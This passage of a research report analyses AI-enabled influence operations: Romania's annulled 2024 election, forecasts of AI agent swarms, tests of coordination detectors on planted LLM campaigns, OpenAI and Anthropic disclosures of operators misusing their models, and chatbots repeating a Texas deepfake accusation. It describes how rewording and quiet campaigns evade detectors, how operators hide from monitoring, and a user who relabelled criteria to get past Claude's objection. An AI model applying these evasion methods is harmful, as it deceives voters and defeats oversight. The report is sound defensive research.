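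The Court did not list foreign interference among its grounds for the annulment. Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, confirmed in November 2026 that Russian influence was not the legal reason (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Proving that Russia ran the campaign, or failing to prove it, would therefore not by itself show whether the Court was right.

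### Who ran and paid for the campaign

The evidence of coordination is strong, and much of it concerns real people. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) describes a Telegram channel that opened in June 2024 and gave Georgescu's supporters instructions and ready-made clips to share on TikTok. The channel's owners deleted its content on the day of the annulment, but DFRLab, which investigates online influence, had already archived much of it. The investigative outlet VSquare describes three overlapping groups: fake accounts that liked and shared posts, real activists who organised on Telegram and Discord, and paid influencers.

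There is less agreement about the fake accounts. The declassified notes described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. TikTok announced in late 2024 that it had removed a network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu, and later more than 27,000 accounts that a seller of fake engagement had used to promote him and AUR. But TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with his campaign, according to documents a US congressional committee released in 2026.

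These statements can all be true if the campaign's supporters rented accounts from a seller with many customers. The accounts would then be fake and coordinated but would not belong to the campaign. TikTok also had an interest in playing down the problem, because it was under investigation. Outsiders can't settle the question because only TikTok has the full login and device records.

Payments left better evidence. Bogdan Peșchir, a programmer known on TikTok as "bogpr", sent money to TikTok users, partly through virtual gifts that viewers can give during live broadcasts. Viewers could see the gifts arriving, but not why he was sending them. In October 2026 prosecutors sent him to trial on charges of 874 acts of voter bribery worth nearly $300,000 (Pușcaș, 2026, *Finanțatorul lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok, trimis în judecată*).

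Peșchir paid TikTok users $381,000, according to intelligence notes reported by VSquare. In March 2025, prosecutors accused him of 265 acts of bribery worth $879,000. They have since more than tripled the number of alleged acts but cut the total amount by two thirds. They may have dropped payments that they could not connect to votes. No court has yet ruled on whether the remaining payments were bribes.

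Prosecutors also have messages between Peșchir and Georgescu's official TikTok account from the day before the vote. Mediafax's *STENOGRAME Pariuri pe victoria lui Georgescu* (2026) reports that the messages were about Georgescu's rising view counts and bets on his victory. Whoever was using the official account then told Peșchir that they were deleting the conversation and advised him to do the same. The messages are good evidence that someone running the account knew the funder, but they don't show that Georgescu wrote them or directed the payments.

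Part of Georgescu's promotion began with a TikTok campaign funded by a rival party. The National Liberal Party (PNL), whose candidate was Nicolae Ciucă, hired the agency Kensington Communication to run it. Influencers described an ideal president without naming one, and comments under their videos named Georgescu. The agency denies taking money to promote him and calls the Interior Ministry's report on the campaign hasty, according to Codruț (2026), in *Kensington Communication spune că nu a luat bani*.

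Kensington argues that someone hijacked its campaign, and it filed a criminal complaint in December 2024. Pușcaș (2026) reports in *Misterul campaniei PNL care l-a favorizat pe Călin Georgescu persistă* that prosecutors were still investigating two years later and would not say whether they had any suspects. Some commenters may simply have thought that the description fitted Georgescu. In either case, an investigator who assumed that the campaign's beneficiary had paid for it would have been wrong about this part.

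In August 2026 Romania's High Court cleared the way for Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to stand trial in a separate case over alleged actions against the constitutional order, according to *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (Dumitrescu, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Potra's group planned violent unrest after the annulment. Georgescu denies involvement. A conviction would not establish who organised the TikTok campaign, which came before the alleged plot.

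### AI, Russia and the effect on votes

OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis by a Warsaw research centre, quotes the Court's ruling as finding that Georgescu used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence". The Court did not identify an AI tool, an AI-generated video or an AI-controlled account. It also objected to promotion through platforms' algorithms, as the European Court of Human Rights records in *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. Those algorithms are a kind of AI, but TikTok runs them and every candidate on the platform depends on them.

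Romania is a poor example of an election overturned by AI, though people often cite it as one. The presidency's 2026 list of the grounds for annulment does not mention AI, and the best-documented methods (cutting video clips, paying influencers and renting fake accounts) do not require it. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, told reporters that AI had generated much of the social media promotion, according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. That may be true, but he was summarising a case for the press.

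Florența also called Georgescu a beneficiary of Russian "hybrid war actions", which leaves open whether he knew about them. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* explains that part of the case for Russian direction is the campaign's resemblance to Kremlin operations in Ukraine and Moldova. Resemblance is weak evidence when anyone can buy the same services. A South African agency offered influencers up to $1,000 a video, and the campaign also used Fame Up, an ordinary app that matches brands with influencers. The intelligence services may have stronger evidence that they have not published.

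The presidency argues that the Court did not have to measure the effect on votes, and that the distortion was evidently large because Georgescu rose from 3% in the polls to 23% in two weeks. A rise that large needs explaining, but the polls may have missed his supporters, and voters may have turned to him late because they were angry with the main parties. The size of the rise doesn't show how much of it was due to hidden payments and how much to videos people liked.

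In the official results, Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu. To put Georgescu in the second round, the campaign would have had to win him roughly that many votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or half as many if it took them directly from Ciolacu. But Elena Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even a very small effect could have changed who faced Georgescu. No available method could measure an effect that small. The wider dispute over whether influence operations generally change votes is covered later, with the estimates of undetected exploitation.

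The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It is examining whether the company properly assessed and limited the risks that its recommendation system and paid political content posed to elections. The Commission could fine TikTok for weak safeguards without deciding who exploited them.

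### What an AI swarm would change

The Romanian campaign needed volunteers, influencers and rented accounts, and many of these people left messages or payment records. Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about AI swarms in *Science* in January 2026, expect swarms to need far fewer people. Each of the five properties in their definition of a swarm affects what an investigator could find.

1. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, so an account can have a long and consistent history.
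2. They pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, which removes the copied text.
3. They adapt in real time to replies and to what the platform promotes, so their behaviour keeps changing.
4. They need little human supervision, which leaves fewer staff to make mistakes, confess or leak.
5. They can work across several platforms, so each company sees only part of the operation.

In the earlier example, variation reduces the number of matches between accounts until it falls within the range that chance or shared interests would produce. But a swarm's accounts still have to push its message, so they can't be completely independent. Detection therefore depends on whether their remaining similarity is greater than that between real people who agree with each other.

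Schroeder and colleagues treat AI-generated deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as documented. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text as training data. They call their account of how swarms would harm democracy through false consensus, mass harassment and declining trust in elections conditional, and they expect platform design and public scepticism to affect how much of this harm occurs.

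Schroeder and colleagues also note that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to run fake accounts, reached a narrow audience on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that constrained such operations. But cheaper posts would not necessarily reach more people, because real users would still have limited attention.

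The same limit applies to the suggestion that swarms might run millions of small experiments to find the most persuasive wording. An operator needs about 160,000 views of each version to tell reliably whether a new wording raises the reaction rate from 1% to 1.1% of viewers. A million such tests would take more than 300 billion views. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,400 views of each version, so swarms could quickly learn to avoid bad messages but would have much more difficulty perfecting good ones.

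### Simulated swarms and planted campaigns

Researchers have begun to test these predictions with simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. In one version, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they met regularly to vote on tactics.

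The campaigners began to support each other without human direction. Those who knew only the goal directed 82% of their reshares to other campaigners' posts, and the share rose to 96% when they knew who their teammates were. Holding meetings did not increase it further (94%). An operator may therefore not need to send agents detailed instructions like those investigators found on Telegram in Romania.

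But the campaigners were easy to pick out. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for ordinary agents. Their choices of which posts to reshare were also about three times as similar. This gap probably overstates how visible a real swarm would be, because the ten campaigners all supported one candidate while the ordinary agents belonged to two opposing camps. A fairer comparison would be with real supporters of the same candidate. The researchers also asked the agents to gain attention, not to hide.

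Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a harder test by planting AI-written campaigns among real Telegram channels. They collected more than a million messages from 195 channels during the 2025 conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, then added groups of 5 to 20 fake channels that mixed ordinary posts with invented stories. Because they had created the fakes, they knew which channels belonged to the planted campaigns, although some of the real channels may also have been coordinating.

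Each traditional detector found only the trace it was designed for. One that matched identical text caught every campaign that copied and pasted its posts, but did no better than chance when AI reworded each post. A newer detector that compared the meaning of posts ranked the fake channels above virtually all real ones in every campaign that pushed its message often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This is good evidence that rewording alone does not hide a swarm.

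Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. For the hardest campaign to detect, the detector still ranked a random fake channel above a random real one 87% of the time, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found no fakes. To catch 8 of the 10 fake channels, the detector also had to flag about 32 real ones (16.6% of all real channels), so roughly four in five flagged channels were real.

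Nor did the errors fall evenly across political groups.

| Real channels, by perspective | Share wrongly flagged in the search for the quiet campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

These rates are rough because some groups were small. The Israeli group, for example, had only eight channels. The rates also depend on the detector. During the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, a detector that compared wording falsely flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements look alike to a detector even if nobody coordinates them. A platform that acted on such flags could unintentionally silence one political side more than another.

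The test also favored the detector by making fake channels unusually common, with a campaign of 10 making up about 5% of the total. For the louder campaigns, the detector caught 80% of the fakes while wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of real channels. On a platform with 100,000 real channels, that rate could mean wrongly flagging 300 of them to catch 8 of a campaign's 10 fakes.

### Proposed remedies

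Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms more expensive and riskier to run, since they don't expect any defence to stop every one. Their first proposal is for platforms to monitor live traffic continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits. Monitoring behaviour instead of opinions would spare platforms from deciding what is true, but it isn't fully neutral, because the Telegram results show that behaviour differs between political communities. Audits would need to report false positives for each community, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend.

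Governments could also misuse mandatory monitoring. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials might punish platforms selectively or enforce the rules in a biased way. They add that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation, so the people writing the rules may benefit from weak ones. They are most wary of their own suggestion that defensive AI agents could post labelled replies to manipulation, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent.

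The second proposal is to test detectors on simulated swarms before real ones appear. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried this by building an AI-run copy of the Telegram channels. Every detector failed there, including the one that compared meaning, which had worked well on real data. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones, so they all looked like part of a campaign. Planting simulated campaigns in real data is therefore a better test than simulating the entire platform.

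The same failure may occur on real platforms if ordinary users increasingly let AI write their posts, because genuine posts may become more alike and campaigns harder to pick out. In the simulation, the false positives also included ordinary channels that repeated the campaign's stories, so a detector may mistake people persuaded by a campaign for the people running it.

A third proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. In Romania, such a body could have separated the claims about fake accounts, paid influencers, AI and Russia, and stated how strong the evidence was for each. It probably could not have done so in the two days before the Court ruled, and it would have needed TikTok's records. Political pressure could also close it, as DiResta says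 happened to the Stanford Internet Observatory.

The fourth is proof of personhood, or showing that a real human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. It would make a thousand fake personas much more expensive, but it threatens privacy and anonymity, as identity checks on public comments and surveys do. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people lack identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts.

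Romania's activists and influencers were real people, so they would have passed such a check, and it would not have shown who was paying them. The check would help most against rented fake accounts. Disclosure of who pays for political content would have been more useful against the influencer campaign.

### Who is able to look

All these remedies depend on someone having enough data. Coordination is especially hard to find in a sample of posts, because a match appears only if the sample includes both posts. If researchers receive a random 10% of posts, they see about 1% of the matches. The pair of accounts that posted in the same minute 20 times would show 0.2 matches on average, so it would look ordinary.

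Researchers outside the platforms have lost much of their access to platform data. Twitter, now X, stopped letting software tools collect its data for free in 2023, and many academics could not afford the paid version. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open to fewer people.

The Digital Services Act restores some of this access. Large platforms must let qualifying researchers study public data about risks to the EU, including risks to elections. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators have also been able to request internal data. This could include the records needed to test a claim like the one about 25,000 accounts, though platforms can object if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

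Researchers' legal right to request platform data does not guarantee that they get usable data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Vetting researchers also takes time, and operators can delete evidence within hours, as the owners of the Romanian Telegram channel did. Letting researchers request data months later works much better if platforms have to preserve it in the meantime.

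Detecting coordination also raises privacy objections, because the data that reveal it best, such as devices, locations and private contacts, would reveal a great deal about innocent users too. Researchers can work in secure facilities and publish only totals, but totals are harder for others to check. Schroeder and colleagues propose that an observatory should receive narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data, which would limit both the harm from a leak and what the observatory could find.

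The US government has cut back its own monitoring. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the cybersecurity agency CISA halted its work on election disinformation. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation in April. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which combined intelligence from different agencies. Officials justified the cuts largely by accusing such units of helping to censor Americans.

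That objection is serious, because a government unit that reports posts to platforms can put pressure on lawful speech even if it cannot remove the posts itself. But the units also had information that attribution often requires and academics cannot obtain, such as intercepted communications and foreign payment records. Intelligence agencies may still collect this information, but with fewer people assigned to connect it to what platforms see. AI companies have other evidence, because operators who use their models leave a record of the requests that produced the posts.

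## Influence operations that AI companies found in their own records

A social media company usually learns of an influence operation after the posts appear. The company whose AI model the operators used may have records of earlier stages, including their instructions, drafts and reports to superiors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published accounts of operations they found in such records. These accounts are often good evidence of what the operators were doing, but they seldom establish who paid for the operation.

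### What an AI company can and cannot see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases from about eight months. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user also had it score staff members' articles and recommend whom to fire. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program called "fake_news_3.py". Social media users could have seen the resulting posts and videos, but not the contracts or the program.

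Anthropic says it cannot directly observe an operation after the operation goes live. To learn where a text went and who read it, investigators have to search the web for matching wording or ask other companies. Anthropic matched some of the work that Russian state media staff did with Claude to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and to text that aired. It could not tell what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

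Operators also combine models from different companies. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not make the images, so another company's model probably did.

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures their reach but not their effect. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six, and campaigns that get into mainstream media are in Category Four. Anthropic applies the scale unevenly. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three and a French agency's network in Category Two, although it found no evidence that either had spread beyond its own accounts and channels.

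### One operator, two AI companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that sold "influence as a service", running more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. Anthropic found the operation using classifiers that check requests and answers, and software that summarises large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns of misuse.

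The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure may be a poor measure of their audience, because a persona can like or answer a stranger's post without the stranger noticing. No post went viral, but this doesn't show that the service failed, because the operator was aiming for steady engagement. The messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic said it had not confirmed a link to any state.

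OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects this operation to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024 under the name "A2Z". The operator may have moved to Claude after the ban or used both services all along. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

### OpenAI's cases from 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described one ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

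The status report included an unusual hashtag, which OpenAI found on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The campaign's videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views each. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so the surviving posts may understate its reach.

Other status reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify all of this, and people reporting to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. It is more believable that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments, because that figure is unflattering to the operation.

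OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two more groups. Both wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, since OpenAI does not allow access from China. One group posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. It also had ChatGPT edit its work reports. OpenAI judged that the group's members probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, but did not name the company or the clients.

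The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". It put this group in Category One and found no meaningful spread for the data centre group either.

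In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Users who wrote in Russian had asked ChatGPT for posts promoting it and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase was probably a machine translation.

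OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Outside reporting supports part of this account. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliated. Most posts had few views, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

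OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes the operation with the highest rating. Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. OpenAI would have had far less to find if the operators had written these reports themselves.

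### Anthropic's nine cases

The table summarises Anthropic's account of each case in its September 2026 report.

| Operation | What led Anthropic to it | Scale | Category | How far the attribution went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Tip from the group All Eyes on Wagner | Daily output through a radio station | 4 | Directed by the Russian state |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Investigation already under way in the region | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles | 2 | Agency named, customers unknown |
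| BBS Bilisim, a Turkish firm, in Malaysia | Internal detection | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 | Firm named, no client confirmed |
| Russian state media staff | Internal detection | Four operations | None given | Outlets named with high confidence |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Internal investigation | Three operations in at least six languages | 3 | Three institutions named |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League party | Internal investigation | At least 300 false stories | 3 | One person, no proof of party involvement |
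| Campaign aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Internal investigation | Over 500 social media channels scraped | 2 | At least four staff of the group's media, central control unverified |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | One user, batches of 50 tweets | 1 | Operator's real identity unknown |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigation | About 300 fake accounts | 3 | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, high confidence |

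Two of the nine investigations began with outside tips, which suggests that Anthropic's own systems had not yet flagged those users. The techniques for detecting coordination described in the previous section also helped. The French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic contradicts itself about whether ghost-written testimony reached its intended audience. In its summary of trends, it says it observed such testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In its description of the Emirati case, it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached that audience.

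### The chain from an account to a sponsor

To attribute an operation fully, investigators have to connect the account to an operator, the operator to an organisation, and the organisation to a sponsor who ordered or paid for the work, and they need different evidence for each link.

Investigators can tie an account to an operator through connection records, language, working hours and reused files, but this evidence may show only what kind of person was typing. The traffic-light mistake on the Burke Institute's website suggests that whoever made it speaks a Slavic language, but it doesn't identify their employer or, with certainty, their country.

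Operators often provide the best evidence of which organisation they work for. The Iranian users repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and their documents carried official footers. Since a user can lie or boast, Anthropic also checked the roles of the people involved against public sources.

AI companies rarely have the contracts, payments or client instructions that would show who sponsored an operation, because clients deal with the contractor and don't need to log in to the model. Anthropic could name LKM Company but was "not able to independently confirm which customers commissioned this content". It saw signs of a customer with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, partly because the sites ran 318 articles on Congo. Those were under 4% of the total, which is weak evidence on its own. The early followers of the network's X accounts are a better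 clue, because most of them had ties to Congo.

In the Emirati case, a file that the operator reused across hundreds of sessions named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. The file shows whom its author meant to impress, but it doesn't prove that the officials asked for anything. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it has not published.

Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. If an analyst is 90% sure of each of the three links, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of being right. At 80% per link, the chance is 51%. A headline that names a government is therefore much less certain than one that names a contractor, even if every step looks sound.

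Contractors make it especially hard to identify an operation's sponsor. LKM's network took different political sides for different audiences, so guessing the sponsor from the message would have given a different answer on each site. Staff may not know the sponsor either. The Latin American employees of Mia Clark's centre apparently did their research in good faith (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They could not have named Russia even if they had told investigators everything they knew.

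Style has also become weaker evidence. In the MEK case, an operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his writing and hold conversations with his contacts. Groups also borrow each other's material. An account in the tariff campaign posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, and OpenAI said this was not enough to connect the two operations conclusively.

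### Careless operators are easier to catch

Many of the known operators did little to hide what they were doing. One uploaded police status reports to an American company's chatbot, and the Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A more careful user might ask only for a translation or an edit. OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees falls into this grey zone, where the request could be innocent. It looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests, partly to avoid disrupting ordinary users' work.

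Suppose 1,000 influence operations use a model that an AI company monitors, and 200 of them are careless. If the company finds half of the careless operations and 2% of the careful ones, it will find 100 careless operations and 16 careful ones. If it publishes every case it finds, about 86% of its published cases will be careless operations, although 80% of all the operations were careful.

These numbers are invented. The companies do catch some people who try to hide, including the Emirati operator, who had built the campaign to be untraceable. But the known cases are a poor guide to how skilled the other operators are. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel ones.

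### Models on the operators' own machines

An operator who runs an open-weight model on private servers leaves no requests in an AI company's records. The Chinese status reports mentioned trials of two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen, though OpenAI could not confirm the trials.

The evidence is better for CopyCop, a Russian network that has set up hundreds of fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network very likely uses uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Some published articles still contained the model's replies to the operator, including a remark about its knowledge cutoff. These replies show that an AI wrote the text, but not where the AI was running.

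The evidence for private servers comes from outside the AI companies' records. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, complained publicly about the Western bias of existing models and discussed retraining an uncensored Llama on Russian state news. A French television interview showed code on his screen for running models locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have said that Russian military intelligence helped pay for his servers. The exact version of Llama is less certain, because Recorded Future inferred it partly from which uncensored versions were popular.

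Recorded Future found CopyCop's sites without access to any prompts. Thirty-five of the sites, aimed at Americans, had been registered on the same day. Recorded Future suspects that the uncensored models followed instructions less reliably, which would explain the remnants in the articles. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer open-weight models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four, and have reached Five. A network that the AI companies couldn't observe has therefore had more success than most of those they caught. Self-hosted operations may not generally do better, though, because researchers are more likely to notice one that attracts attention.

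### What the GoLaxy leak revealed

Leaked documents can fill gaps that AI companies and platforms cannot. In August 2025, *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson, drew attention to internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that offers AI-driven propaganda. The leak runs to 399 pages, and GoLaxy grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

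GoLaxy advertises itself as a firm that analyses public sentiment. In the documents, it claims it can reshape opinion on behalf of the Chinese government, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that the company had compiled profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* adds that the company used DeepSeek.

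The documents are strong evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions and ties to the state, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. A company seeking government contracts has an incentive to overstate its abilities, and a profile of a politician does not show that the company ran an operation against that person. Benson told The Record that he was "very skeptical" when he first saw the files. In a discussion hosted by Lawfare, the researchers described operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024, and said their effect was difficult to measure.

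Leaked documents can show who a contractor works for, which an AI company's records usually don't. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) uses the GoLaxy papers as an unusually detailed example of how private firms help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. But nobody can count on a leak, and there is no way to know how many similar companies have kept their files secure.

### Did the AI text matter?

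OpenAI argues that a post's reach depends more on the account that publishes it than on the use of AI. Its clearest example involves Rybar, a Russian network with a large following. A user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

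The views differ by a factor of about 2,600 and the followers by about 725, so audience size could account for much of the gap in views. But there were only six tweets, all written by AI, so the comparison can't show whether people would have written better or worse ones. It also treats follower counts as fixed, though being able to produce text easily with AI might help an operator keep more accounts active long enough to build an audience.

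Other cases support the view that an operation's reach depends on how its content is distributed. In Anthropic's report, the widest genuine reach came through state radio and television. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the campaigns in OpenAI's October report that placed false stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI investigated another operation that placed articles on African news sites under the name of an apparently invented scholar. Its largest known Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

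Companies that sell AI benefit from finding that AI text was not decisive and that they often stop operations before anyone sees them. OpenAI had a further interest in its June report, because the Chinese groups were attacking the data centres it depends on and, in related posts, OpenAI itself. In the report, OpenAI describes its mission as building "democratic AI". It calls the American debate about data centres legitimate, but readers could still associate ordinary objections to them with a Chinese campaign that hardly anyone saw.

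The reports also include admissions that reflect poorly on the companies. For example, when Claude objected to the political scoring of staff in the Central African Republic, the user relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. Outsiders can check the public evidence in a case, such as a copied article or a matching tweet, but not the prompts, the connection records or the cases that a company decided not to publish.

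## Political influence inside private chatbot conversations

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him at school. Within a day, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the accusation when a monitoring company asked about it. Anyone could find the videos and see their view counts, but each AI answer was visible only to the person who asked.

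### The video and who made it

The account used the name of a real former pupil of Talarico, who taught in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. The next day, a reporter for Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) phoned the former pupil, who said that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him. Detection software rated the videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The phone call is much better evidence, because a real victim might use AI to disguise their face, so the software could not have shown that the accusation was false.

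*Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the account dated from September. About 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, and then larger political accounts shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers. The security company Alethea counted over 850,000 views in the first 24 hours, according to *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (YAC News, 2026). X removed the original posts, but copies were still online a week later.

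Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, said on 21 October that it had "high confidence" that a Russian operation called Storm-1516 made the videos. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, called this likely in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). He found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. In 2024, the operation spread a very similar false story about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

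The similarity to the Walz story is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could have copied that hoax from news coverage. The overlap between accounts is stronger evidence, though it would be weaker if the accounts were for hire, as some in Romania were.

There is less official confirmation. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said after a classified briefing that Russia was waging a misinformation campaign against Democrats (Landay, 2026, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*). Warner named Talarico as one of the targets. But they could not reveal the evidence, and they belong to the party under attack. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (Shalev, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reports finding no statement naming Russia from the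 director of national intelligence, the FBI or the cybersecurity agency CISA by the night before the election.

### What the AI tools answered

Almost 24 hours after the videos appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the matter. A good answer would have been that an unverified account had posted an accusation and that no reliable source supported it.

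Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no reports of the accusation from established outlets. Researchers call this kind of gap a data void, where people are asking about a subject that hardly any trustworthy sources have covered yet.

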